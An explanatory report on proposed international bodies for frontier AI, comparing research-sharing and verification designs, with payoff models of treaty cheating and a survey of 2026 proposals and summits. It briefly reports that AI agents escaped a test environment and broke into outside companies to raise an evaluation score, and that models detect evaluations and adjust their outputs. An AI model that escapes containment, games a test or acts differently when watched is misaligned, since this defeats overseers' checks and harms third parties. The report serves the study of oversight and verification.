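# International technical bodies for frontier AI: research cooperation and verified agreements

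## Two kinds of body: sharing research and enforcing commitments

An international technical body for frontier AI would be an organisation in which several states put experts to work on how to understand, test and oversee the most capable AI systems. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many versions, and most lean towards one of two kinds. A research-sharing body pools research, tests or scientific assessments and places no limit on what its members may build. A verification body checks whether its members keep specific commitments and reports what it finds.

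Proposals for both kinds of body are often named after existing institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, mentions two that proposals often copy. They are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. People who call for a "CERN for AI" usually want shared research, while those who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually want inspectors.

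Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a commitment. It is distinct from enforcement, which is what states do once they learn of a breach, such as imposing sanctions or cutting off supplies.

### Frontier AI, evaluations and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. Because these models are general-purpose, the same one can help a chemist look for a medicine or help someone else look for a poison. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, so a rule written around particular models would soon cover only old ones.

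An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might ask a model to break into a practice computer network and compare the result with a professional's. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points to two weaknesses in this arrangement. First, if a company declines to give access, no one has to tell Parliament or the public. Second, frontier models can detect that they are being evaluated, with up to 80% accuracy, and adjust their outputs. A law that made testing compulsory would fix the first weakness, but models could still detect the tests and adjust their outputs.

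Compute is the computing power that trains or runs AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari gives three reasons why regulators favour compute over data or algorithms: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny chips to a buyer, and operations can be counted. The chips are also concentrated in a few places. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put roughly three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. A limit that bound only those two countries would therefore cover about 90% of that performance.

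Compute is still an imperfect stand-in for ability. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years, and many more actors could afford it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call the compute threshold at which a given control stops working the "enforcement breaking point".

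### Why states might want such a body

AI products cross borders, and so does the damage from accidents and misuse. A state with strict rules can still be harmed by a cyberweapon made with a model trained abroad, so Ho and colleagues doubt that national regulation is enough even within the state that adopts it.

A state that restrains its own AI developers may fall behind if others do not do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives this as the main reason for verification, since states may refuse to limit their AI development if they cannot trust others to limit theirs. The lead at risk may be short. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

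*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of rivals cooperating on dangerous technology during the Cold War and after. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. It asked for nothing in return, and both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation. The Open Skies Treaty, by contrast, depended on member states letting one another, including rivals, fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory with sensors that all of them had agreed on.

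### What the body might do

Ho and colleagues list eight functions an international institution could perform. Four concern science and technology: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving more people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

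"International Institutions for Advanced AI" groups governance functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together and give them compute and access to models. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy AI systems and distribute them to countries that lack them. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, support their use and possibly monitor compliance.

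In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed a wider sample of 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models by function. The table compares the two typologies and applies the distinction between research-sharing and verification to both.

| Main work | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | Research-sharing |
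| Do research together | AI Safety Project | International joint research | Research-sharing, unless it holds a monopoly |
| Agree on aims and norms | (none) | Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Neither: a forum |
| Set standards, align regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordination of policy and regulation | In between |
| Monitor, inspect, restrict | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Verification |
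| Warn of emergencies and respond | (none) | Stabilisation and emergency response | In between |
| Spread the technology | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access | In between |

A standards organisation falls between the two kinds of body because its role depends so much on whether it checks compliance. Ho and colleagues describe a range of options. States could report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The organisation could review whether national regulators do their job, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Or it could detect and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive.

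Joint research can also require enforcement. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Andrea Miotti for a Multilateral AGI Consortium, which would run the world's only advanced AI facility while a global moratorium stopped everyone else from building systems above a set compute threshold. The consortium would do research, but somebody would have to police the moratorium. An institution that distributes AI may need verification too, because it may offer its technology only to states that accept rules and submit to checks. An emergency body mostly passes on warnings, which is close to sharing research, although one proposal in the review would also let such a body censor uploads of highly dangerous models.

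Maas and Villalobos suggest several combinations, including a regulator that also monitors and verifies. But both typologies date from 2023 and classify ideas, most of which nobody has tried for AI. Maas and Villalobos found most proposals vague about the attributes an institution would need. They also record objections to the inspection model. Drexel and Depp argue that such intense oversight may be too difficult to negotiate even if it works technically, and Howard argues that central control over frontier AI would entrench the companies that already lead.

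In their mapping of functions to goals, Ho and colleagues judge that monitoring compliance and controlling inputs help manage geopolitical risk, meaning the pressure on states to neglect safety in order to compete, but that safety research and scientific consensus do not.

### Why a limit needs stronger powers than a shared test

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two states each have a method for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. A state that shares its method loses 1 in the effort of writing it up and handing it over, but gains 2 because developers in the other country will catch dangerous models that could have harmed people in both. If the other state shares its method too, the first state gains another 2.

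Now suppose the same two states agree to limit their AI development. If both keep the limit, each gets 3. If only one secretly cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1.

| A state's choice | Payoff if the other state cooperates | Payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Share the test method | 3 | 1 |
| Keep the method to itself | 2 | 0 |
| Keep the limit | 3 | 0 |
| Break the limit in secret | 4 | 1 |

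In both columns, a state does better by sharing the method than by withholding it, so each state can share without watching the other. Under the limit, a state does better in both columns by cheating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states, left to themselves, cheat and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3.

Detection and punishment can change the result. Let *p* be the chance that the other side detects a breach and *L* the loss that the cheating state then suffers. Cheating is now worth 4 − *pL* on average, while compliance is worth 3, so the state complies only if *pL* is at least 1. The chance of detection must be at least 50% if the penalty is 2, and at least 25% if it is 4. If the penalty is 1, detection must be certain, and if it is less than 1, even an inspectorate that detects every breach cannot make the limit hold.

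A research-sharing body can operate with money, experts and voluntary contributions, but a verification body needs the right to see things that a member may want to hide, and it must expect capable attempts to evade its checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for states that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on evasion.

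*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out a fuller version of this game, in which a leading state and a follower agree to pause frontier development. The payoff is 2.5 for keeping the pause, 3.2 for cheating successfully, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. If the other side catches a cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat's payoff drops to 1.0. Successful cheating therefore gains 0.7 over keeping the pause, and being caught reduces the cheat's payoff by 2.2, so a detection chance of about 32% (0.7/2.2) is enough to deter cheating.

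That threshold is encouragingly low, but the payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says two of the values behind them were chosen without evidence. The threshold is also only the level of monitoring at which a government that weighs its expected payoffs stops gaining from a breach. A government that cheats anyway at that level still succeeds 68% of the time.

### Late findings and weak penalties

Detection helps only if it comes early enough to act on. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Both sides keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After 12 months of compliance the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after 24 months in 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would therefore detect one that began at the start of the pause before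 the follower caught up, but would be too late if it began a year in.

To keep the same odds of a timely finding, monitoring must cut the average time to a finding from about 31 months at the start to about 15 months after two years. In the main example, neither state finds the agreement worth the cost of monitoring after month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never begin.

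These dates depend heavily on the assumption that being overtaken, even briefly, is a serious loss. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The follower gains little if all that matters is who finishes first. Other researchers worry about much shorter intervals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if checks ran almost in real time, a cheating state would have to complete some decisive action perhaps within hours.

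A separate difficulty is that states, not the body, usually impose the penalty. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of verification under START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. Inspectors can collect the information and help evaluate the cheating, but countermeasures are up to governments. In Gan's game, the countermeasure is that the other state resumes development, and the threat is believable because that state's payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting.

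According to Finke, states could also respond to a breach by imposing sanctions or taking the matter to the UN Security Council, as with other international agreements. In a more ambitious design, the parties would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could stop a violator by withholding them. Finke cautiously assumes that no such keys exist and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. In the example above, that motive would be enough to secure compliance only if the lost reputation were worth at least 1.

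### When sharing is not free

The case for sharing assumes that a state can share a test method without giving away anything else of value. Bucknall and colleagues identify several ways this assumption can fail. Shared safety research can advance AI capabilities in general, or help a rival more than the state that shares it. Cooperation can also expose secrets or let a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw in jointly developed software.

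Their example of a safety technique that also improves performance is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Evaluations for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons capabilities are sensitive for another reason, which is that they may draw on information that governments keep secret.

If a leak of this kind lowers the sharing state's payoff by another 2, both payoffs in the first row of the table fall, to 1 and −1. Withholding the method is then the better choice whatever the other state does. So whether a research-sharing body can work depends on what its members share. Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification methods and common protocols may be especially suitable areas for cooperation. They base this on an analysis of the technical risks, not on measurements of how much capability past cooperation leaked. If they are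 right, rivals could develop inspection tools together well before they agree on any limit.

Inspection can also leak secrets, and Ho and colleagues note that states may fear losing them to adversaries through international inspectors. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses up, so it leaves out this security risk. The two kinds of body could also conflict if an agreement restricts research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) distinguishes controlled research, which inspectors would monitor, from banned research. An organisation that both shared findings and enforced such a rule would need to decide which of its own results it could release.

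### Five questions to ask of any body

Five questions help compare institutions that otherwise have little in common: who belongs, what members must do, what the body may see, what happens after a breach, and how long the body took to build.

A smaller body can act faster but reaches fewer countries. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of frontier AI states might deal with urgent risks first, but warn that a club of like-minded countries may find it harder to enlist others later. A club that limited compute without either the United States or China would miss much of what it wanted to control.

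A member's duties can be as light as contributing to a report. They can also include declaring large training runs, or holding back once a model reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which a duty or consultation begins. The body's access needs to match those duties. A body that only compares test methods may never need to enter a data centre, but one that certifies a limit on training has to find out about undeclared runs.

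It matters who decides that a breach has occurred and who then acts, since an accurate finding may lead to no action if the members disagree about the response.

Delay matters more for AI than for most subjects of international agreement. Maas and Villalobos report the criticism that the IAEA, founded in 1957, was still gaining important verification powers in 1997. For AI, part of the delay would be technical. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

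## The proposals of 2026 for a new international body

Between May and November 2026, AI companies, more than a thousand of their employees, the leaders of about 20 countries and the UN Secretary-General all called for international work on frontier AI. They mostly named tasks that states or experts should take on together. None put forward a draft treaty, and they mostly left open how much power a body would have to carry out these tasks.

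On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. According to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), the agents broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised international coordination before the break-ins, but most of the proposals came afterward.

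### The open letter by AI company staff

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of frontier AI companies, appeared in the last week of July. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). In automated AI development, AI systems do the research and engineering for the next AI systems.

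The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to coordinate a slowdown. This reasoning is close to the prisoner's dilemma described in the previous section.

The letter is therefore a request for research meant to make later limits possible. A technical tool might be a way to confirm, without reading the owner's code, that a data centre is not carrying out a large training run. A governance tool might be an agreed procedure for deciding when a slowdown begins and ends. These examples are illustrations, as the signatories gave no list. A state could join such a project without accepting any limit, and Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods to be among the safer subjects for rivals to research together. But a state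 could also take part for years and then decline to use the results.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list of signatories made on 28 July, lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous, and the total soon passed 1,200. According to Notebookcheck, the signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies. This is good evidence that people who build frontier models expect automated research to speed up soon and want a way to slow it. It is weaker evidence that the tools can work, since agreeing to study them commits a company to very little.

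Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that recent dealings with Washington might explain it. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials raised concerns. The US government could thus already hold back a single American model. The signatories wanted it to help create a comparable way to slow developers in several countries at once, which it did not have.

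### OpenAI: from an inspecting authority to voluntary standards

OpenAI's position has changed a good deal over three years. In 2023 its leaders called for an international authority, comparable to the IAEA, for AI projects above a certain level of capability or resources. It would have been a verification body with some regulatory powers, able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

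In May 2026, OpenAI backed a looser proposal for a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), an Express Tribune article based on a Bloomberg report. The body would reportedly develop safety benchmarks, share information on risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. It could also give the two rivals a place to talk. These are mostly the functions of a research-sharing body, and the article mentions no right of inspection.

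OpenAI set out a fuller plan on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The plan centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. It wants the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier AI, including standards for recursive self-improvement.

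NDTV Profit reports in *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* that the standards could cover how to measure capabilities, track progress towards self-improvement, oversee automated research with people, and report incidents. Common severity levels would matter for incident reporting, because countries' reports cannot be compared if one counts an agent's escape from a test environment as a serious incident and another does not count it at all.

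National governments would decide whether and how to write the standards into law, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). OpenAI says the framework is not meant to license or approve models, or to require review before release. It would build on the existing AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. InfoCom lists ten countries with such institutes, and China is not among them.

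Proposals had shifted from an inspecting authority in 2023 to voluntary standards by September 2026. The later version is much easier to start because experts can write a common incident scale without any state revealing secrets. However, it would not stop a developer in a country that ignored the standards.

### Anthropic on what a pause would need

Anthropic addressed verification more directly in *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The company wants governments and developers to be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier work, and it expects that it would do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says a pause would require well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts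 it and who adjudicates.

Those last three items are harder than they look. Suppose the trigger is a model that can do most of a research team's work. One developer may report that its model falls just short of that, and a rival may dispute the test. Unless the parties have agreed beforehand whose finding counts, the pause could fail to start.

Anthropic treats detecting a breach as a lower standard than verifying compliance, but it thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, the chips and data centres have many ordinary uses, and a developer who secretly continues could take the lead. This is compatible with Ansari's point that outsiders can detect large training runs, because finding a data centre is different from knowing how it is being used. A satellite can find a large data centre, but the same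 chips may answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next.

The company cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, as proof that verification of complex technology is possible. It adds that the infrastructure and trust behind such regimes took decades to build, and that there is not that much time for AI.

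The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, also names time as the first obstacle in its reply, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. It warns that a system that keeps rewriting its own algorithms may become impossible for its operators to understand. An outside inspector, who knows the system less well, would find it even harder to understand. This is a reason to have checks in place before research is fully automated, but it does not show that anyone can build them in time.

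Others doubted the company's motives, or at least its chances of finding partners. Fortune (2026) noted in June that Anthropic had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and thought it unlikely that rivals with upcoming listings of their own would agree to a coordinated pause. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the arrangement would be viable only if both the United States and China took part.

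### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay starts from two worries. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by one executive.

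He does not want to halt training. By "pacing" he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
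2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, while taking the problem of verifying compliance seriously.

Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would also help when a model can tell it is being tested, because an evaluator who can look at training records and internal incidents need not rely only on the finished model's answers.

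Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who also welcomed the essay, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but verifying a limit on research requires access to the company's internal work. A rule about release would also not have covered the July break-in, since those agents escaped from a test.

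The international step is the least developed of the three. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described it as American coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The essay mainly added principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic had described a temporary pause as an option worth having, but in the essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. An international body built on this later position would therefore check the speed of development and the safeguards around it.

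### A standards authority run by the companies

In late September the news site The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), who had not independently confirmed the report, wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had said what enforcement powers it would have.

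The new authority would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Unlike FINRA, which works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, it would have no government oversight. The companies first wanted a federal overseer, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

An authority of this kind could start quickly and would have members who know how frontier models work. Its weakness is that the firms it judges would also run it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised the same objection to Amodei's essay. He agreed that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He concluded that someone other than Amodei should set the pace. An international body would meet this objection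 only if governments, rather than the companies, controlled its standards and appointed the people who apply them.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September, the day OpenAI published its standards plan, a group of political leaders headed by those of Norway and Finland issued a short joint statement. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains three requests.

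The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

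The requests depend on one another. States can meet about a crossed threshold only if somebody knows that a model has crossed it, and that requires evaluators with access inside the company. If two countries use different tests, they may disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the institution would also need common standards.

The word "enable" could cover very different roles. An institution could enable verification by sending its own inspectors into data centres, or by publishing test methods and leaving the checking to national authorities. The second role would make it much closer to a research-sharing body. Convening is also a modest power. If a model proved able to carry out AI research unaided, the institution could bring governments to a meeting, but the leaders did not propose requiring the developer to stop in the meantime or giving the meeting the power to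 order a stop.

A few days later, German foreign minister Johann Wadephul gave some detail. He told the General Assembly that companies should have to test their most advanced models before release and report serious security flaws, backed by national and regional oversight (Shorouk News' *فاديفول يدعو الأمم المتحدة إلى تحمل مسئولية أكبر تجاه الذكاء الاصطناعي*). Enforcement would stay with authorities that already have legal power over companies. The proposal conflicts with OpenAI's plan, which excludes mandatory review before release.

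The official page of 21 September lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. Besides Norway and Finland, the countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The statement remained open, and HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that by late November the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, put the number at 32 states and the Commission.

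The increase from 20 to 32 signatories in two months is a sign of real interest, but the states that have not signed matter more. The signatories could agree among themselves on tests and incident reports. However, according to figures Gomes cites, all countries other than the United States and China together hold only about a tenth of the world's AI cluster performance, so the signatories could not limit most frontier training.

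### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. He said that states should develop the framework within the next year and that independent and credible oversight should back it. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

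Gill explained before the summit that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, and that it was neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres wanted compatible national approaches rather than a single model. *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (WAM, 2026) reports that he spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents and more capacity for countries to test AI in local contexts.

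Most of that is research-sharing, except for the oversight. Guterres wants independent experts to examine advanced models, which they can do only if the developer agrees or a law compels it. A framework that is not a treaty creates no such law, so a legal right of access would have to come from each national government.

The summit produced no agreement between states, and the organisers had not planned for one. The Berliner Zeitung article *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal without firm financial commitments. Guterres had proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with a target of about three billion dollars in initial pledges, but the declaration named no donors. Gill cited a count that shows the need for such help, with 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income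 ones.

It was also unclear which states would formally support the appeal. Gill had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He promised to advise his successor, who will be in office for most of the time before the deadline, to make the framework a priority.

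The table sets out the powers in the proposals addressed to governments.

| Proposal | Powers or tasks specified | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July | Develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Members, institution, funding, deadline, who would use the tools |
| OpenAI's standards, September | Write common measurements, oversight standards and incident protocols | Whether any state adopts them |
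| Finnish-Norwegian call, September | Set standards, enable verification, convene states at thresholds | Who inspects, where the thresholds lie, what follows a breach |
| Guterres's framework, November | Coordinate tests, standards and incident reports, with independent oversight | Who oversees, with what right of access, what follows a breach |

### Objections and replies

The most serious opposition comes from the United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most. At the General Assembly in September, President Trump dismissed the idea of controlling AI through what he called a "globalist scheme", according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026). He wanted to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development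 and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Supporters in the companies reply to Washington by appealing to American interests. OpenAI argues that the United States should lead on standards because otherwise a fragmented and conflict-ridden system will develop around it (Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*). Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would provide more time without giving up the American lead. To protect that lead, he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and strengthening protection against model theft (The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

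But the Chinese government resents the same measures that reassure the American government. The length of a slowdown is also a problem. Amodei hopes that a slowdown could provide an extra year or two, while Finke put the American lead at about seven months. If American companies alone lost 12 months and Chinese developers kept their speed, the Chinese would end up about five months ahead. Export controls might slow Chinese developers enough to prevent this, and their progress may depend partly on American advances, so any Chinese lead could be smaller. Still, a slowdown of that length would be hard to defend in Washington unless China took part or the controls worked very well.

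Another objection is that an international body would hold back innovation. When the General Assembly appointed a UN scientific panel on AI in February, the US representative urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The Brussels Times noted that the heads of Nvidia and Meta also want to develop AI at full speed.

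The proposals differ in how much they would delay AI development. A common incident scale and research on verification tools would delay nothing. Mandatory testing before release would delay some models, and a limit on the pace of research would slow progress by design. Amodei accepts slower progress, and argues that it will still seem fast and that today's models give safety researchers enough to study for the extra time to be useful. Anthropic's June publication gives a better argument for caution about limits, which is that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least careful developers catch up. This argument counts against a limit that nobody can verify, and supports developing ways to verify one first.

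Many observers doubt that governments will act without a crisis. The HeadTopics report on Guterres's deadline, based on AFP reporting, called international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for dominance. Shorouk News observed that the UN's failure to keep the peace weakens its authority to write new global rules. Berliner Zeitung pointed to another difficulty for the UN, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which states had just extended to 2028.

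The July break-in was a small test of this view. Within about two months, it had helped bring about the open letter, Amodei's plan and the Finnish-Norwegian call. The US and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but at home the US government settled for a voluntary accord with the companies. As Amodei wrote, the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. A worse incident might lead to more, but the parties would then have to design a body in a hurry, without the tools they need, which do not yet exist. This is the best reason to do the research now, as the letter asks.

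In July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, suggested that groups of states can act before all 193 UN members agree, as coalitions have done on climate and human rights. She was speaking mainly about protecting children from AI, but her point was general (Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

Such a coalition would have some leverage over AI companies even without the United States and China, because the companies want to sell to its members. By the time of the Bridgetown summit, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed French President Emmanuel Macron's own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Security. Macron told the summit that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Mia Mottley,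 the prime minister of Barbados, wanted buyers to have the right to switch off what they had bought. Conditions like these could change how companies test the models they sell abroad, but would have much less effect on a model that a company keeps for its own research.

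## Research cooperation: the network of AI safety institutes and a joint laboratory

Governments already run one small body for sharing research on frontier AI, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which connects the government bodies that test AI models. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The nine countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

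The network changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) confirms. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became the network's coordinator at the same time, and the ten members stayed the same. The new name fits their joint work fairly well, since most of it has been about how to measure AI models.

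### What the members owe one another

Members of the network have few duties. No member has to test a particular model, hand over a result or let another member into a laboratory. In their mission statement, the members describe the network as "a forum", according to the launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the US standards agency. They agreed to work together on safety research, testing methods and interpreting test results, and to share information with countries that have less expertise. They also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, such as being transparent and reproducible.

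The fact sheet gives no budget for the network. It announces more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images used for fraud, but that money was for the donors' own programmes. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, and the total comes to about $11 million only if it includes just one year of that pledge. Counted that way, the largest contribution was $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency that the Trump administration closed the following year.

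These light duties made the network quick to set up. Governments signed a statement of intent in Seoul in May 2024, and the institutes had finished their first joint test six months later.

### Three institutes test the same model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran their first joint test, a pilot in which each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. One, GSM8K, consists of primary-school maths problems. Another, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about a text, including some that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up.

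The institutes chose these tests to compare methods, and the tests were easy for a model of that size. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the institutes still got different scores.

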